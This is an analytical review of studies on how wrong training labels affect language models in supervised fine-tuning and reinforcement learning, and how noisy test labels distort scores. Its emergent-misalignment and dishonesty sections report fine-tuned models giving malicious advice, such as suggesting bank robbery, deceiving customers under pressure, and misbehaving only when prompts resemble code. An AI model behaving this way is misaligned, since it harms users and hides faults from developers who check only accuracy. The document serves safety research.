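In one careful experiment, making 10% of the training labels wrong at random did not measurably reduce a language model's accuracy. At 20%, losses across several models and tasks range from almost nothing to about 7 points. Errors that follow a pattern reduce accuracy more than random ones. Examples that consistently give harmful advice can also change how a model behaves on unrelated questions, even when its accuracy stays the same. Few experiments test error rates of 1–5%, about what a cleaned dataset might still contain.

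### Choosing between options

Khan and Misri ran a careful experiment with Laya, their model for choosing among options, which has about 395 million weights. A language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test items. The researchers then changed a share of the training labels, either at random or to the option most easily confused with the correct one, and left the test labels alone. In the second case, a group of login questions might all be relabeled as password questions.

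They also trained a much simpler classifier, which counts words and letter sequences, on the same wrong labels. With the original labels, Laya scored 86.9% and the simple classifier 85.9%.

| Training labels made wrong | Points lost by Laya | Points lost by the word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 20%, random | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 40%, random | 8.7 | 19.5 |
| 20%, confusable | 7.4 | 10.1 |

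Each figure for Laya with added errors comes from a single run. Four runs with the original labels all scored between 86.8% and 86.9%, so the losses at 20% and above are probably real, although runs with wrong labels may vary more. The 10% result is less certain, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4, so a loss of one point is possible. The model trained with 10% of labels wrong answered 8.1% of test items differently from the original model. Two models trained on the original labels differ on 9.5%, so making 10% of labels wrong changed the answers no more than retraining would.

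The simple classifier lost 3 points on the same labels, so those errors can do harm. Laya probably lost less because of its pretraining, since both started from almost the same accuracy.

Khan and Misri also estimated how many correctly labeled examples would have given the same accuracy as the 2,818 examples with errors. The estimate was about 1,100 with 20% random errors and about 455 with 20% confusable errors, so the errors raised the amount of data needed by factors of 2.6 and 6.2. The square rule in the previous section gives only 1.6 and 2.8 for a twelve-option task. The comparison is rough because some of the tasks have only three options. Accuracy also barely rises with the last few hundred examples, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimated number of examples.

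Wrong labels seem to hurt more when there is less data. With half as many examples, 20% random errors lowered the score by 5.6 points instead of 3.4, again in single runs.

### Writing the answer

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tests models that write their answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion) on three tasks, each with 10,000 or 20,000 training examples. Depending on the task, a wrong label was the opposite sentiment for a review, the answer to a different question, or an unrelated French sentence in place of a translation. The test labels stayed correct. All scores below are out of 100, but each task has its own measure.

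| Task | Model | No added errors | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions about a passage | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| English to French | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
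| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

When 20% of the fine-tuning data was wrong, the losses ranged from 0.1 to 7.1 points. In the two larger models, translation scores fell the least, perhaps because unrelated French sentences have little in common that a model could learn.

Some of these scores are unreliable. Llama-2 answered questions far better with 40% of labels wrong than with 30%, and it classified reviews slightly better with 30% wrong than with none, which suggests that chance in training affects the scores a great deal. To check this, the researchers trained Llama-2 on sentiment three more times with 40% of labels wrong. It scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, the last well below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. They repeated only the 40% condition, where the right label has a majority of just 60 to 40, so scores may vary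 less with 20% wrong.

It also matters which labels are changed. For GPT-2 on sentiment, changing the 40% of labels with the most estimated influence on the model gave 75.5%, while changing a random 40% gave 82.3%. The table uses the 75.5% figure, so its errors were apparently selected to be damaging. Ordinary mistakes at the same rate would probably lower the score less.

In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on Amazon product reviews, once with the right star ratings and once with deliberately wrong ones, and tested both models on other tasks. Their result seems to suggest that wrong labels do no harm.

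| Test | Right ratings | Wrong ratings | Model before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipkart reviews (three options) | 15.9% | 16.8% | 63.6% |
| IMDB film reviews (two options) | 48.7% | 48.8% | 51.5% |
| GSM8K school mathematics | 3.3% | 4.0% | 9.8% |

The wrong ratings did no extra damage because performance was already so low that it could hardly fall further. Both models are close to guessing on IMDB, close to zero on mathematics, and far worse on Flipkart than the model they started from. The scores also don't match the paper's main results, in which a model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews gets 40.0%, 69.1% and 13.0% on the same three tests. For this comparison, the paper doesn't report the share of ratings changed or the models' accuracy on Amazon reviews, where the effect of wrong ratings would be most likely to show.

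### GPT-4o with 10% to 90% correct data

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested a larger model over a wider range. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, in which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers were correct. The rest were obviously wrong in one version and subtly wrong in another, except in coding, which had only the obvious version. They ran each of the 35 combinations three times. A language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 new questions per field, and a separate test checked for harmful answers to questions outside the field.

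The paper's abstract says that 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance in the field, but its results section calls the effect "insignificant". The share of answers graded poor or dangerous in the paper's own tables supports the results section.

| Obviously wrong training data | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
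| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 75% | 29% | 57% | 55% | 41% |
| 90% | 49% | 84% | 75% | 90% |

The claim of dramatic harm probably comes from the choice of baseline. The point marked "100% correct" in the paper's graphs is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so the change from there to "90% correct" includes the effects of both the fine-tuning and the wrong answers. In finance, the grader rated 89% of the original model's answers excellent, but only 16% after fine-tuning with 10% wrong data, 14% with 25% wrong, and 17% with 50% wrong. The large drop most likely comes from the fine-tuning itself, since it doesn't grow when errors become five times as common. The training answers may have been shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's own. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 correct answers would have settled the question, but the experiment doesn't include one.

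Subtle errors seemed to do less harm within the field. When 75% of the legal data was wrong, 41% of answers were poor or dangerous if the errors in the data were obvious, and 10% if they were subtle. But the grader may have missed subtle mistakes in the answers, just as a human checker might miss them in the training data.

On questions outside their field, the finance models gave no harmful answers until more than half of their data was wrong. With 75% wrong, the rate of harmful answers was 9.5% for models trained on obvious errors and 5.0% for those trained on subtle ones. With 90% wrong, the rates were 22.5% for obvious errors and 38.9% for subtle ones. The coding models gave no harmful answers at any share of wrong data. The health table repeats every figure from the finance table, so it provides no evidence about health.

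These zeros don't rule out rare failures. A model that gives no dangerous answers to 100 questions could still give them up to about 3% of the time.

### Emergent misalignment

The test on outside questions follows a discovery by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as misaligned behavior that fine-tuning causes outside the training domain and that is more than a loss of ability.

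*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

To find out why, the team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Wang and colleagues think the model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens a bad character because such a character is more likely than a helpful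 one to give it. That character would also behave badly in other ways.

They then varied the share of bad data in sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with coding data it appeared only when 75% was insecure. At 5% bad data, the bad-character feature was already clearly more active, though the model gave no misaligned answers in the test. This suggests that the 25% and 75% thresholds partly reflect how sensitive the test is.

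Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence for that in *Conditional misalignment*. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three to six times on each mixture. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to write their answers inside a piece of Python code.

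| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, answers inside code | GPT-4.1, answers inside code |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Some misalignment remained in this format when insecure code made up only 5% of the training data. Mixing in good data mostly taught the models when to misbehave. For GPT-4o, varying the share of bad data between 20% and 90% made little difference.

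In a second experiment, the bad examples were poisonous recipes for fish dishes, and the good ones were safe recipes for other dishes. GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to "hey I feel bored", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual honesty, didn't fall. The main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions for any mixture, but the appendix shows that GPT-4.1 already gave some with 10% poisonous recipes.

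The same problem affects repair by further training. Wang and colleagues reduced a misaligned model's score on their test to 0.1% by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat, and the models still misbehaved when prompts looked like code. The shorter training may have worked better because its examples came from the same field as the original fine-tuning data, but a test with ordinary questions couldn't show whether it removed the behavior or only hid it.

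*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also finds that adding good data does little to weaken behavior tied to a cue. Qwen 2.5 14B, trained on harmful medical data, misbehaved at most 0.5% of the time without the cue. With the cue, it misbehaved 22.8% of the time when no good data was added and 18.5% with the largest amount.

### Dishonesty after 1% bad advice

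*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest threshold. The researchers added bad medical advice to a common set of 10,000 instructions and fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A 1% share is about 100 bad examples. They tested whether the models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In one test, a model with information that a product contains harmful substances must answer customers' questions about it.

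Qwen's honesty score fell 25% from its level before fine-tuning, and Llama's fell 8%. These are relative changes, so a score of 60 would fall to 45 for Qwen and about 55 for Llama. A comparison with models fine-tuned only on the clean instructions is fairer and shows a larger effect. Qwen then lost more than 30% when 1% of the fine-tuning data was wrong, and Llama lost about 40% when 2% was wrong.

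A second test of deception is much less clear.

| Bad medical advice | Llama, deceptive answers | Qwen, deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, but fine-tuned | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 2% | not listed | 22.8% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 30.6% | not listed |
| 50% | 26.7% | not listed |

Llama was less deceptive with 5% bad advice than with none, and with 50% than with 30%. Hu and colleagues say that Qwen shows clear misalignment at 2%, but the percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 questions. On a test that size, the rise from 18.9% to 22.8% is only seven answers, which sampling error alone could produce. The steady rise in Qwen's rate is better evidence than any single increase.

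With 5% bad advice in the fine-tuning data, both models scored at least as high as their clean versions on tests of general ability (MMLU and school mathematics). A developer who checked only accuracy would therefore not have noticed a problem.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a follow-up with four models, again finds that a 1–5% share of bad samples is enough to cause substantial dishonesty. Lowering the share from 50% brought improvements that the report calls marginal but measurable.

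### Why the thresholds disagree

The lowest share at which each experiment found an effect runs from 1% to 75%.

| Study | Model | Bad data | What the test looks for | Lowest share with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Medical advice | Dishonesty under pressure | 1% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Misaligned answers inside code | 5% |
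| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Subtly wrong health advice | Bad-character feature | 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Subtly wrong health advice | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Financial advice | Harmful answers to outside questions | 75% |

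Much of this spread comes from differences between the tests. Tests that put pressure on the model, imitate its training data or examine its internals give lower thresholds than ordinary questions do. The way answers are sampled also matters. Ouyang and colleagues had the model give only its single most likely answer, which can hide a behavior that would appear in one answer out of twenty, while Dubiński and colleagues drew 100 varied answers to each question.

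*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the figures also depend on the model, the data and the grader. Some of the measured change may not come from bad data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that even training on secure code weakens alignment somewhat, and cites a finding that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%. It therefore subtracts the result for secure code from the result for insecure code. The missing baseline in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment matters for the same reason.

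A single threshold may not exist, even for one model and one test. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traces misalignment to individual training examples and finds that some bad examples contribute much more than others, so two datasets with 5% bad advice could have quite different effects.

### Careless errors and consistently harmful advice

The two groups of experiments use different kinds of wrong examples. In Khan and Misri's experiments, random errors assign customer messages to various wrong departments. In the safety experiments, researchers asked a language model to write insecure code or harmful advice, so every bad example is wrong in the same direction. Dangerous health tips are much more consistent with a bad character than misrouted messages are. Careless errors are therefore unlikely to cause emergent misalignment at the same rates, although none of these studies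 directly compares the two kinds of error at equal shares of the data.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than cartoonish advice such as never seeing a doctor. Wrong mathematics can also affect honesty, though the evidence is mixed. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either correct solutions or deliberately wrong ones. On one honesty test, the model scored 56.9 after training on the correct solutions and 34.3 after training on the wrong ones, but on another test the wrong solutions had the opposite effect. Every solution in the deliberately wrong set was wrong, which ordinary carelessness would not produce.

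Data written by people gives a rough idea of how ordinary flaws in training data affect a model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on such data and found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. This is mildly reassuring about everyday mistakes, but nobody had counted the errors in those datasets.

Real datasets can contain both scattered mistakes and bad advice repeated hundreds of times, and only the repeated advice resembles the data in the safety experiments.

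### Shares of 1–5%

No experiment here measures how much a language model loses when 1–5% of its fine-tuning labels have ordinary errors. Khan and Misri estimate the loss by drawing a straight line between their results. At 3.5%, the share of test labels that a second language model disagreed with, the estimated loss is about 0.1 points for random errors and about 1.3 for confusable errors. The straight line is a guess. The loss was negligible at 10% and larger at 20%, which suggests that it may grow slowly at first and faster later.

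The baseline's training data probably contains errors too, because its labels came from the same process as the disputed test labels. The "clean" model may already have learned from a few percent of wrong labels, so the experiment measures the harm from adding more.

Measuring such small losses would take a very large test. If the loss is proportional to the error rate, the result at 20% implies that 2% of random errors would lower the score by about 0.3 points. Khan and Misri's comparison, with 1,065 test items, has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Reducing that to 0.3 points would take more than 20,000 items, and several training runs to average out the differences between them. Confusable errors would be easier to detect, since the same calculation gives a loss of 0.7 points, which would take about 5,000 items to measure. An overall score could still hide serious damage to one small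 class, for the reasons in the previous section.

The direct evidence at 1–5% is stronger for consistently harmful examples, but still narrow. It covers deliberately bad medical advice and insecure code, and the effects appear mainly under pressure, in the model's internals, or on prompts that resemble the bad data. The number of bad examples may also matter more than their share. Wang and colleagues kept every dataset at 6,000 examples, so the number and share always rose together. In a set of a million examples, 1% would be 10,000 pieces of bad advice, a hundred times as many as Hu and colleagues used. These experiments can't show whether the additional good data would offset that much bad advice.

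## Does reinforcement learning tolerate wrong answer keys?

Reinforcement learning tolerates random errors in its rewards better than wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes. In one experiment, reversing 40% of the rewards at random lowered a model's score by about 4 points. In another, answers copied from the model's own mistakes lowered the score by about 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the answer key and by nearly 10 points when they made up all of it. An earlier paper reported that entirely wrong keys worked almost as well as right ones, but at least 16% of its "wrong" labels were right.

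### How a wrong key changes training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each training question, and a checking program rewards each with 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version, the push on answer i is proportional to its advantage:

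A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and the model answers 12 five times, 14 twice and 10 once. If the answer key is correct, the mean reward is 5/8 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each answer of 12 has an advantage of 0.375/0.48, or 0.77.

| Rewards | Each 12 (five answers) | Each 14 (two answers) | The 10 (one answer) |
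|---|---|---|---|
| Right key, 12 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Wrong key, 14 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Wrong key, 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right key, rewards reversed | −0.77 | +1.29 | +1.29 |

If the key is 14, training pushes the model away from the right answer, 12. It also reinforces each 14 more strongly than it reinforced each 12 under the right key, because a reward is further above the average when fewer answers earn one. If the key is 7, no answer earns a reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

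*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a key like 14 active noise and a key like 7 inactive noise. The distinction doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on every wrong label, including answers the model would never have written.

### The claims of tolerance

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each training problem 64 times and took its most common answer as the label. They kept only the problems where that label disagreed with the official key. They then rewarded the model for matching these wrong labels and compared the results with those from other rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems.

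| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 points |
| The "wrong" label | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, kept the right keys but reversed the rewards on a random share of the questions, as in the last row of the first table. Reversal changes the direction of every push but not its size. If it happens to a share p of questions, the average push is

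(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

With 40% of rewards reversed, the push still has the right direction but only a fifth of its strength, and at 50% it disappears. The results from Lv and colleagues fit this well, although they used PPO, an older algorithm that compares rewards with a second model's predictions instead of a group average. Qwen-2.5-7B peaked at 75.85% on MATH-500 with correct rewards and at 72.02% with 40% reversed, and training failed with 50% reversed.

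Lv and colleagues describe this as a rise from about 5% to 72%, but Shao and colleagues, using a different prompt, measured the same model at 41.6% before training. Much of the rise from 5% was therefore probably the model learning to present its answers in the expected form, so the 5% baseline makes the noise look less harmful than it was. With 41.6% as the baseline, the reversed rewards removed about 11% of the gain.

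### Gains that don't come from the labels

A reward assigned by coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training on any of the flawed rewards, about 90% or more of its answers contained code. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

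Researchers disagree about how random rewards strengthen such habits. GRPO limits how much one update can change the probability of each piece of text. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favors behavior that is already common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards, combined with this limit, mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

Leakage of test problems into training data may also inflate the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the Qwen model's training data ends, Shao and colleagues' flawed rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct labels did clearly better.

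The flawed rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models. Still, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows the effect isn't unique to Qwen. The score of one version of OLMo-2 rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after training with coin-toss rewards on prompts of random tokens, provided the prompt also included instructions for solving a math problem.

Shao and colleagues write in the February 2026 revision of their abstract that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In the conference version, they recommend using such rewards as a control. A model trained on wrong keys may improve a great deal, but its gains can be attributed to the keys only if it beats a model trained on a reward that ignores correctness.

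### Right answers among the "wrong" labels

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) ran that comparison and also checked Shao and colleagues' labels. They found that eight of 20 randomly sampled "wrong" labels were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the official key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognize the same answer in a different format.

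To remove supposedly wrong labels that were actually right, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. A symbolic checker and then GPT-5 compared the labels with these lists. This removed 16.4% of the set, about 2,500 problems, and left 12,769. That share is surprisingly low given the first sample, because if only 16.4% of the labels had been right, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more right ones about 1% of the time. But a final hand check of 100 labels found no errors by the AI judge, which puts its error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

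Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. When all the answer keys were wrong, the model's final score was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so it had learned nothing useful from the wrong keys beyond the format.

The wrong keys were answers the model already tended to give, so it could match them easily. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, and its answers became shorter and less varied. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

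They also tried random numbers as keys, which left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting scores. Most random keys match none of the model's answers, so they should have no effect. One possible explanation is that training reinforces the rare lucky matches very strongly. In Zhu and Kang's groups of 16 answers, a single match has an advantage of 3.87.

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys increased. The average loss across the tests was 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points with 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe, but the evidence at 10% is weak. On 500 questions, 1.5 points is seven or eight answers, which is within sampling error. The AIME result is also imprecise because the 2024 and 2025 competitions have only 60 questions in total, so 10 points is six answers.

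Zhu and Kang call the earlier finding invalid, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Training on "wrong" labels instead of right ones lowered the MATH-500 score by 5.0 points for Shao and colleagues' model and by 9.0 points for Zhu and Kang's. Of Shao and colleagues' "wrong" labels, 16.4% were right, but if the drop in score grows linearly between 10% and 100% wrong labels, that would explain only about 1.5 points of the 4-point difference.

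Some of the rest may come from differences in training, because Zhu and Kang report no run on the uncleaned labels with their own settings. Correct labels could also have contributed more than their share of the set suggests. Shao and colleagues report a gain of 26.0 points from training on a single correctly labeled problem, and this set had about 2,500 such problems.

The episode shows why researchers need to check the wrong labels they add as carefully as the right ones they keep. Suppose they replace a share ν of the labels, a share c of the replacements is actually right, and a share b of the original labels was already wrong. Then

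actual noise rate = ν(1 − c) + (1 − ν)b.

Raising ν from 0 to 100% changes the actual noise rate by 1 − c − b. If c is 16.4% and b is 5%, the change is 78.6 percentage points instead of 100. If the harm is proportional to the noise rate, the experiment understates it by about a fifth.

### Human errors in database questions

Keys copied from a model's mistakes may not resemble the errors people make, so Zhu and Kang also studied BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries that should answer them. In a random sample of 600 training items, they corrected 372 (62%). One author corrected each faulty item and another verified the correction.

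They trained five models separately on the original and corrected items, then tested them on a separate BIRD set that other reviewers had corrected. The models had between 32 billion and 685 billion weights and included versions of Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. Each model was 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original items than when trained on the corrected ones.

This is the best evidence that ordinary human errors harm reinforcement learning. The test has only 498 questions, so each model's drop in score is uncertain by several points, but all five models scored lower. Part of the drop may be due to style, if both groups of reviewers preferred similar ways of writing queries.

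The noise rate was also far higher than in a carefully cleaned dataset. If the score falls in proportion to the noise rate, 2% wrong answer keys would lower it by only about 0.2 to 0.4 points, which is too little for a test of this size to detect.

### Random reversals and repeated mistakes

The two sides report similar losses at similar noise rates. Lv and colleagues called their model robust after it lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40% of rewards reversed. Zhu and Kang called noise destructive, though their best result with 50% wrong keys was just over 3 points below the result with correct keys. They disagree about what happens at higher noise rates, where the type of error matters.

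Gupta and Joshi reconcile the findings in this way, using a measure of how much information the rewards contain:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected).

*Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, analyzes when errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a model learns more slowly when J is between 0 and 1, learns nothing when J is 0, and gets worse when J is below 0. If 40% of rewards are reversed at random, J is 0.2. On a question with the wrong key 14, the checker rejects every right answer, so J can't be above 0.

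The two kinds of error also reinforce different answers. Reversed rewards favor every wrong answer to a question. Because a model's wrong answers to different problems often have little in common, the effects of rewarding them may largely cancel out. Keys copied from the model's most common mistakes instead reinforce its existing tendencies every time.

Memorization probably does not explain the robustness that Lv and colleagues saw, or its limits. Their results cover 150 steps of 128 questions, about 19,000 in all, from a set of 57,000, so the model probably saw each question at most once.

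In some settings, even random errors do more harm than J predicts. Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues argue that reversing rewards for individual answers, instead of for every answer to a question, has little effect on final performance. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

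The base of evidence is narrow, too. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a version of Qwen.

### Can the training algorithm correct for wrong keys?

Zhu and Kang tested five variants of GRPO with 50% of the answer keys wrong. None beat basic GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below basic GRPO with correct keys. One of the five, policy gradient forward correction, is designed for noisy rewards, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate. It did not consistently help on BIRD either.

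Such corrections assume that the chance of a wrong reward depends only on whether the answer is right. The errors then shrink the average update by a predictable amount, and the algorithm can compensate. If the key is 14, however, the update goes in the wrong direction, and the overall noise rate doesn't show which questions have this problem.

The corrections work better when the errors come from the checking program. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, and forward correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

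Yang and colleagues instead try to correct wrong answer keys during training. Training on questions with correct keys improves the model's general ability, so early on it also gets better at questions with wrong keys. Their method replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer has become steadily more common and also ranked first in earlier rounds.

The experiment used Qwen3-4B, 800 training problems, and answer keys that the model was very unlikely to match. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

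| Unmatchable wrong keys | Basic GRPO | With key repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% |

Wrong keys do harm even when the model never matches them, because they waste training questions. Repair recovered most of this loss. Across noise rates from 10% to 90%, it gained an average of 3.6 points with these keys and 3.9 points with wrong keys the model could match.

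Relying on the model's most common answer is risky without such safeguards. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained only on its own majority answers improved briefly, then got rapidly worse as the answers it was learning from became less accurate. Excluding the wrong majority answers kept performance stable. This supports Zhu and Kang's explanation that rewarding a model's own mistakes entrenches them.

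### A few consistent errors

As in supervised training, a few errors about one kind of question can do serious damage. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. Of the 750 training questions, 12 were about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and Llama 3.1 8B answered those 12 correctly before training.

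The researchers changed only the grader's verdicts on those 12 answers, which affected 1.6% of the training questions. On questions it had never trained on, the trained model refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals it had known when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them all. The model's overall refusal rate stayed between 6% and 8%.

Isolated grading errors hardly spread to new questions. Yue and Vance also used a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had learned which wrong answers earned a reward. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of wrong answers, no more than chance.

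The option to refuse probably makes the effect on former-state capitals unusually large. A model can answer "I don't know" to a whole category of questions, whereas a wrong key for one mathematics problem rarely provides an answer to another. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" in models trained with a strict AI judge, Llama gave the right answer for about 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so training had not erased that knowledge.

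## What happens when training and test labels are both noisy?

If the training and test labels contain the same mistakes, a model can raise its test score by learning them. Cleaning only the training labels then makes the model better but can lower its score. A study of skin cancer images shows this clearly, though about a third of its labels were wrong. In two studies of language data, cleaning the training labels raised scores even on the original test labels, and the gain was larger on corrected test labels.

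### The four combinations

With an original and a corrected version of each split, a developer can run four experiments.

| | Original test labels | Corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original training labels | The result developers usually publish | The same model's true score |
| Corrected training labels | The retrained model's recorded score | The retrained model's true score |

The right-hand column shows the true benefit of cleaning the training data. The left-hand column compares the same two models on noisy test labels, so it can understate that benefit or even show a loss. Each row keeps the model fixed, so the difference between its two scores is the effect of the noise in the test labels.

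Comparing a model trained and tested on the original labels with one trained and tested on cleaned labels mixes the effect of cleaner training data with the effect of a cleaner test set. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026), a study of handwriting recognition, separates the two by also scoring the original model on the cleaned test set. In two of its datasets, fewer than 1% of the training samples were faulty, and retraining on cleaned data made a negligible difference. Nearly all of the apparent gain on those datasets came from cleaning the test set.

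### How a model gains by learning mistakes

Developers often label a whole dataset using the same process, then split it into training and test sets. If the labelers call most wolves in snow huskies, both sets contain that error. A model trained on these labels learns to call snowy wolves huskies, and the test labels count that answer as correct. This may have happened with the large ImageNet models that Northcutt and colleagues tested.

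Suppose 5% of the training labels and 5% of the test labels are wrong in the same way, so a test set of 10,000 items has 500 wrong labels. A model trained on the original labels repeats most of these mistakes, while one trained on corrected labels rarely makes them. Both models are right on 90% of the correctly labeled test items.

| | Trained on original labels | Trained on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
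| Right answers on the 9,500 correctly labeled items | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| Right answers on the 500 mislabeled items | 50 | 450 |
| Matches with the 500 wrong labels | 400 | 20 |
| Recorded score | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Score with the 500 items removed | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| True score | 86.0% | 90.0% |

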